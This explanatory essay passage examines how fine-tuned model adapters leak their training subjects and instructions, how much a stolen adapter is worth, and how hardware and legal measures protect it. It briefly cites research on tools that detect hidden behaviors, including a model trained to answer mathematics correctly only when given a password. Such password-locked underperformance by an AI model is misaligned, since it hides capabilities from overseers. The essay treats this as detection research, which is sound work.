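Someone who has none of the training data can also learn its subject by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its base on unrelated web text and compared the activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. The differences pointed to the subject of the training data. One model had learned a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of numbers, and the words recovered from its differences included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

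An AI agent that received these comparisons identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many messages. For more detailed descriptions, the figures were 30 percent and 1 percent. The comparison requires access to the network's internal numbers, so hiding the weights largely protects a fine-tune's subject.

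The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring baking. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, the three models they tested became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training like that used to produce a chat assistant left little or no trace. Mixing in as much ordinary text as specialized text prevented the agent from reliably identifying the subject, but some models learned the intended facts less well.

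A specialist firm's subject is often public, as with Harvey, which is known to train models for lawyers. Revealing the subject matters more when a drug company has fine-tuned a model on an unannounced compound, or a bank has fine-tuned one on documents about a planned takeover.

Researchers have also tried to infer properties of the training data from an adapter's weights alone. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this for LoRA adapters. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100, the network scored 90 for the facial features in an image generator's training pictures, but only 61 for the emotions expressed in a language model's training texts.

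Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, extracted more information from text adapters by training another adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. In one test, each model had learned 100 invented news stories about a single event, and the method recovered the event's headline well, although the headline was never in the training data. However, an adapter trained to report hidden topics was useless for reporting headlines. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) extends the approach to other learned behaviors, including answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. *LoRAcles* describes models that take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them, but reports that these models often invent things and pick up only the most prominent changes.

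These tools were mostly built to find dangerous behavior that someone has hidden in a model, but a thief could use them too. For now, they are much better at identifying the subject an adapter was trained on than at recovering particular records. But they are improving, and a thief could keep a stolen file and analyze it again with later tools.

### Recovering a company's instructions

A company's secret may be a procedure rather than a record. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover skill documents, which are written instructions for how a model should handle one type of task. Some companies build these instructions into an adapter to save space in each prompt.

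The researchers' best method recovered 90 to 93 percent of the instructions in 41 documents from rank-64 adapters that had learned to reproduce the documents, but only 1 to 2 percent from adapters that had learned only from answers that followed those instructions. The latter adapters still delivered about half the improvement that the full document would have given, so they had learned much of the procedure without storing its wording. Similarly, the method in the blog post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* uncovered hidden behavior in 85 to 98 percent of models trained on documents, but in only 18 to 38 percent of those trained on conversations.

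An adapter can nevertheless reveal a procedure through the model's behavior. Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent compare how the base and adapted models behaved and write new instructions. When they gave adapters an arbitrary habit in a text-based household game, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move, the agent described the habit correctly in 10 of 12 attempts. For ordinary good play, the agent did just as well without the adapter, because a capable agent can work out how to play well by itself. The adapter helped only with rules the agent couldn't guess, which are the ones a company is most likely to want to keep secret.

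In these experiments the agent worked from the models' outputs and did not use the tools for looking inside them. A paying customer could try something similar without stealing anything, since the base model is public and the customer is already allowed to query the adapted one.

### What hiding the weights leaves exposed

Keeping the weights secret can do little to protect the training data. In Tan and colleagues' work with two-digit secret codes, the codes that appeared 64 times in the training data took at most 0.03 bits to encode after supervised fine-tuning, so the model would give the right code about 98 percent of the time. Anyone allowed to use the model could get a code by asking for it, even if the company kept the adapter in protected hardware.

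Keeping the weights secret protects training data more when the model's outputs are restricted. The insurance broker's claims adapter returns only a claim type, so its answers can reveal almost nothing about a client's illness. The main danger is theft of the file, and hiding the weights removes most of that danger. The hospital's model writes free text, so even if its weights are secret, a letter about one patient could include details about another. A filter could block known names, but it would probably miss a description that identifies someone without naming them.

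Removing sensitive data before training protects against both theft of the delta and leaks in the model's answers. The hospital could replace names, addresses and patient numbers with invented ones, and the model would learn to write letters just as well, because no future letter needs a former patient's address. Harvey went further and trained Tenet on invented client files, so the adapter contains no real client's secrets.

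Removing identifying details seldom catches all of them, because a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job can together identify a patient even after the name is deleted. Deleting duplicates helps protect the details that remain, since the adapter stored 23.8 bits of an eight-digit number that appeared sixteen times and only 4.5 bits of one that appeared once. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and making fewer passes through the data should reduce the risk further.

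None of this helps when the model is meant to reproduce confidential information. If the manufacturer trains its negotiated prices into an adapter instead of keeping them in a table, it has to restrict who can query the model as strictly as who can copy the adapter file.

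## Which customizations make an adapter worth keeping secret

Restricting access costs money and makes a model less convenient to use, so a company needs some idea of what it would lose if someone copied its adapter. The rule below is an illustration, not an established formula. It puts the value at risk, V, at roughly

V = min(A × T, R) + D

A is the advantage, in money per month, that the adapter gives its owner over the best alternative available to everyone, which may be the public base model with a good prompt or a leading general model. T is the number of months this advantage lasts. R is the rebuild cost, the amount a rival would have to spend to make an equally good adapter. D is the harm that would result if outsiders learned what the adapter contains.

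A thief who copies the file leaves the original behind, so the owner loses only exclusive use of the adapter. If the advantage is worth $10 million in total but a rival could rebuild the adapter for $1 million, a stolen copy saves the rival only $1 million. If those figures were reversed, no sensible rival would rebuild the adapter, but a stolen copy could still earn only $1 million. A rival would therefore pay at most about the smaller of A × T (the total advantage) and R (the rebuilding cost) for the file. D is added to that amount because a leak of medical records does harm even if nobody runs the stolen model.

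When rivals can't buy the data at any price, R is effectively unlimited and only A × T caps the value at risk. This is true of the freight company that rewarded its model according to ten years of customs decisions, because no competitor can get those records. Entering the cost of the chips as R would make the company's adapter look far less valuable than it is.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to rebuild an adapter. Suppose an adapter earns its owner $2 million a month, its advantage would last a year, and a rival could rebuild it in six months for $6 million. The formula gives $6 million. But if the adapter is stolen on the first day, the owner also loses up to six months without competition, worth as much as $12 million, and customers who sign up during such a lead often stay. The loss is larger still if the thief posts the file online, because every competitor then saves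 the cost of rebuilding.

### A hotel's tone of voice

A hotel chain fine-tunes an open model on 1,000 replies to guests so that the model's replies sound like the chain's. An employee paid $40 an hour spends ten minutes choosing and tidying each example, and the training needs about $100 of rented computing. A rival could therefore do the same for about $6,800.

The adapter saves the hotel chain one minute on each of 20,000 replies a month, which is worth about $13,300 a month, or $320,000 over two years. But stealing the adapter would put only $6,800 at risk, provided the chain removed guests' names and complaints from the training examples. Even that figure is probably too high, because every reply the chain sends displays the style and few other hotels want to sound like this one.

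### The cost of rebuilding Tenet

Tenet is at the other end of the scale. Harvey trained it on roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or about 216,000 GPU-hours (150 chips × 60 days × 24 hours). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300's rental price at $10.85 an hour on November 28, so the computing would cost a rival about $2.3 million.

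Thunder Compute (2026), itself a GPU rental company, found public rates in October from $7.10 an hour at Modal to $17.80 at AWS, which would put the bill between $1.5 million and $3.8 million. A run of this kind needs many connected machines, for which Verda charges $11.69 per GPU-hour, or $2.5 million in total. Rivals who can tolerate interruptions may pay far less. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the B300 at $9.50 an hour, but from 99 cents if Nebius can take the machine back.

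The cost of rebuilding an adapter also changes with the price of chips, so one that was expensive to reproduce in the summer may be cheaper by the spring. EconoTimes reported that the B300's price had fallen by 5.7 percent in a week, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips.

The rival would also need practice tasks. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey employed lawyers, some through outside firms, to invent disputes and case files and to grade the models' reasoning. Its training set had about 1,750 tasks, with an average of 50 criteria each. If each task took a lawyer ten hours at $150 an hour, the set would cost $2.6 million. If failed runs required half as much computing again, they would add $1.2 million and bring the total to about $6.1 million, excluding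 engineers' salaries.

A well-informed rival could spend less. Harvey's public Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) would replace some of the lawyers' work, and the rival could rent the training system. Fireworks AI sells one to anyone. It built the software that trains a model together with the software that runs it because, it explains, small numerical differences between the two can make a long reinforcement learning run collapse.

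The other half of the comparison, A × T, is probably smaller. Tenet ranked second on LAB when Harvey announced it, so at least one general model was already better on that test. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the share of tasks passed gives about $30 per passed task for Tenet and $52 for its base model, Kimi K3, before fine-tuning. By November, Muse Ember's cost per passed task was 48 cents, on a slightly revised version of the test.

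If Tenet's lead lasted three months, it would have had to earn Harvey more than $2 million a month to exceed the $6.1 million rebuild cost. Tenet may have earned a good deal on other work, such as contracts, where it came first. The Next Web adds that owning the model saves Harvey from paying a rival each time it calls a general one. But Harvey could also have avoided those payments by running Kimi K3 without training it, so only the savings that depend on Tenet's better work belong in A.

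Harvey used no customer data, so D is close to zero. The value at risk if Tenet's adapter were stolen is therefore unlikely to be much more than $6 million and may be far less, even though Tenet is among the most ambitious customizations of an open base model so far.

### Seven kinds of adapter

The same reasoning gives different answers for different kinds of customization. The ratings in the table are rough, and a particular company's figures could overturn any of them.

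| What the training adds | Advantage while it lasts (A × T) | Rebuild cost (R) | Harm from disclosure (D) | Worth more than ordinary security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and format | Low to moderate | Very low | Very low | No |
| A narrow classifier that cuts costs | High at large volumes | Low to moderate | Depends on the examples | Sometimes |
| Private moderation or fraud rules | Moderate | Moderate | High while the rules are in use | Yes |
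| Facts that change often | Low | Varies | Varies | Keep them out of the weights |
| Stable private facts or client records | Varies | Often no price | High for client records | Yes, if they must be in the weights |
| Skills trained with private scoring and tasks | High until general models catch up | High | Low if the tasks are invented | Yes, and the tasks even more so |
| Large continued pretraining | Moderate to high | High, mostly computing | Depends on the text | Yes, if the text is private |

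The savings from a narrow model depend on how often its owner uses it. Harvey's *Training Frontier Review Table Models With Applied Compute* describes the Review Table product as one of the company's highest-volume workloads. A thief with a hundredth of Harvey's volume would save about a hundredth as much. The thief would also lack the Review Table software, in which Harvey trained the model to find and cite passages. A cheap classifier is still worth guarding if a large competitor does the same job at the same scale and would struggle to collect the labeled examples.

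That calculation doesn't fit a fraud detector, because the likely thief is a criminal rather than a competitor. A payments company may be able to rebuild its detector for $200,000, but a criminal who steals the adapter can test 100,000 versions of a false invoice on their own computer without anyone noticing, then submit one that passes. The same applies to a forum's rules for detecting coordinated abuse. The harm lasts until the company changes the rules and retrains, so a company that can do this in a day has much less at risk than one that needs three months.

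T is very short when an adapter's facts change often. An adapter trained on this week's prices starts giving wrong answers next week, but it can still embarrass the seller by revealing a customer's old negotiated price. Such an adapter soon has a D and no A, the worst combination for its owner.

Some stable facts, such as the names and purposes of a manufacturer's machines, may be useless to outsiders, and an adapter that holds them needs no special care. The reason to keep client records secret is D, which outlasts any advantage, as with the hospital's discharge letters.

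For skills, the rebuild cost depends on who is rebuilding. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Tenet, Nashville, Legal Innovators +* (2026) reports that the information company Thomson Reuters is developing its own open-weight legal model and has a large amount of legal data to train it on, and that the law firm Kirkland seems to be trying something similar with its own data and help from Palantir. These organizations already have much of what a start-up would have to buy, so a stolen adapter would save Thomson Reuters less than it would save a start-up with no lawyers. The owner of a legal adapter should therefore estimate R for the best-placed rival, because that rival can end the owner's lead.

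Continued pretraining on tens of billions of tokens is expensive, but if the text is public code or statutes, a rival needs little except computing and staff to repeat it, and R falls as computing becomes cheaper to rent. If the text is a hospital group's archive, nobody else can obtain it, and the patients' privacy matters more than the computing bill. Training on this scale tends to produce a full set of changed weights instead of a small adapter. Cursor's weights took up about 2 terabytes. That much data is harder to copy unnoticed than a file of a few hundred megabytes, but it is also harder to fit into protected hardware.

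### The price of protection

V is the loss if a theft happens, so a company should compare the price of protection with V multiplied by the reduction in the chance of theft. If better security lowers that chance from 3 to 1 percent a year, it is worth up to $120,000 a year for an adapter with $6 million at risk and up to $136 a year for the hotel's adapter.

The cheapest strong protection is for the company to keep the adapter on a server it controls and send customers only text. It has to run the model somewhere anyway, so the extra cost is mostly for encrypting stored files, strictly limiting who can copy them, and recording who did. The company still has to trust its administrators and, if it rents the server, the cloud operator.

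*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes services that run thousands of adapters on one shared base, loading each into a GPU when a request needs it. Some also save memory by reusing intermediate results when different customers send similar prompts. This sharing can leak information from one customer to another, so a company that rents part of such a service depends on the provider to keep customers isolated. The danger is more direct for the prompts than for the adapter, but a company that puts confidential documents in its prompts should care about both.

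Protected hardware removes the need to trust the cloud operator with the unencrypted adapter. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) proposed running the whole model in such hardware for fields like health care and finance, where security worries have slowed the use of language models. Li and colleagues built their service this way, using Intel TDX, a feature of some server processors that shields a virtual machine's memory from the operator.

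When the service starts, the processor produces a signed report identifying the software inside. The adapter's owner compares the report with the version it approved and sends the decryption key only if they match. The customer makes its own check before sending a prompt. The service never writes the decrypted adapter to disk. Before one test, an automatic update had changed three entries in the virtual machine's startup software, so the check failed and the owner did not send the key. The check worked as intended, but it also means that a routine update can take a product offline until both parties approve the new version.

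These checks and encrypted connections added about a quarter of a second to each request, or 2.6 percent for a model with 8 billion weights. Both programs in that comparison ran on the same protected processor. Using a processor instead of a GPU adds much more time. In a separate speed test, the same model took 15.1 seconds per reply on the protected processor and 0.41 seconds on an Nvidia H20 GPU in its own protected mode. Li and colleagues suggest the slower setup for jobs that can wait, such as drafting meeting minutes. They also checked the GPU's identity, but tested the full two-sided release of secrets only on the processor.

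The model also used 29 of the machine's 32 gigabytes of memory. The largest open models have more than a hundred times as many weights, so protecting an adapter like Tenet's would require protected GPUs or a way to leave the public base model outside the protected memory.

LoRATEE, a 2025 system, takes the second approach. As Li and colleagues describe it, the adapter stays in protected hardware while an ordinary GPU does most of the public base model's computation. This makes sense when only the adapter is secret. But a GPU operator who observed enough of the adapter's inputs and outputs could calculate its matrices, so any design of this kind must hide or disguise at least some of the numbers passing between the GPU and the protected hardware.

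All of this hardware has weaknesses. In the TDX service, both parties have to trust Intel's chips and certificates and all the software they approved. The signed report shows which program is running, but an attacker who controls the host may still learn something from timing or patterns of memory use. Li and colleagues cite two published attacks on TDX that use such signals. A company whose adapter holds client records might reasonably decide that hardware in its own building is safest.

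### Adapters on customers' devices

A phone or laptop belongs to the user, who can copy any file on it, so a company has fewer options there. *LoREnc* removes the strongest few patterns, L, from each matrix W of the base model and adds them to the adapter BA. It then splits off the strongest patterns of this combination as a key, K, which protected hardware keeps. The device stores the damaged base, W − L, and the rest of the adapter, B′A′. An authorized user gets the exact customized model, because

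(W − L) + B′A′ + K = W + BA

Without the key, a protected version of the small model GPT-2 only repeated a letter and a quotation mark. For an image generator, the protection added less than 1 percent to the computing, with the time measured on part of the network running on a phone. *LoREnc* claims practical resistance to known attacks, not the mathematical guarantee of ordinary encryption, and it doesn't cover theft of the keys or attacks on the hardware that holds them.

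The method is most useful when the base is also secret. If W is public, a thief can download it and add the stored B′A′. By the equation above, the result differs from the customized model by K − L. Since L contains the base's strongest patterns, and an adapter's changes are usually small by comparison, K is probably close to L. The thief would then have most of the adapter without the key. The *LoREnc* experiments tested whether an attacker could recover a secret base, so they don't show how well the method protects an adapter on a public one. A company using a public base should encrypt the whole adapter or keep it off the device.

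### Moving the secret out of the weights

A company can also reduce D itself by keeping private facts out of the weights, as the manufacturer does by keeping its prices in a searchable table. The manufacturer already has to protect the table because its sales staff use it, so the additional security costs little.

The retrieved prices still pass through the model's prompt. If an outside company hosts the model, its staff or an intruder could see a few prices at a time, whereas a stolen adapter could expose many at once. For most companies, accepting the smaller exposure is a good tradeoff. A company that can't accept it needs to run the model itself or use hardware that protects prompts as well as weights.

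Retrieval doesn't help with Tenet's skill at working through files, or with fraud rules that an adapter has learned from thousands of examples and nobody has written down. In both cases, the company has to protect the weights or accept the risk.

### When the law treats an adapter as a trade secret

A trade secret needs no registration, but its owner has to show that it qualifies. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3) requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also derive economic value from the fact that others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it through proper means. The European Union's Directive 2016/943 similarly requires that people in the field don't generally know the information or have ready access to it, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder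 has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

An adapter that is expensive to rebuild can fairly easily meet the first of these ideas, that it has value because it is secret. The hotel's adapter is a harder case. Nobody outside the chain could work out its exact numbers, and the Directive protects a "precise configuration" even if its parts are known, but a competitor could argue that anyone can make an equally good adapter in a few weeks, so keeping this one secret adds almost nothing to its value. The Directive's preamble also excludes trivial information. The chain would have a stronger trade secret claim over any unpublished guest correspondence used to train the adapter than over the adapter itself.

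The preamble is more useful to the owner of a fraud detector, because it treats likely harm to the holder's business or financial interests as a sign of commercial value. The owner could therefore rely on the damage disclosure would do, even if the detector were cheap to rebuild. Privacy and confidentiality laws protect the people in client records more directly, and those laws apply whether or not the adapter is a trade secret.

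The second idea, reasonable steps, depends on the circumstances, and neither law requires the strongest technology available. Encryption, limited access and confidentiality agreements may be enough for a model on a private server, even without a protected processor. A company that posts its adapter publicly no longer has a secret. A company that sends customers the merged weights without restrictions is also in a weak position, because they can subtract the public base model's weights to recover the adapter's changes. If an adapter is easy to rebuild, only modest precautions make economic sense, but a court may consider them careless.

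Trade-secret law lets an adapter's owner sue people who took the secret improperly. It doesn't stop a rival from independently training its own adapter, and it generally lets a rival study a lawfully obtained product and imitate it, unless a contract forbids this. Under American law, the owner can recover its actual loss and any further unjust gain by the thief. For an adapter that a rival could have rebuilt for $6,800, both sums may be smaller than the cost of suing.
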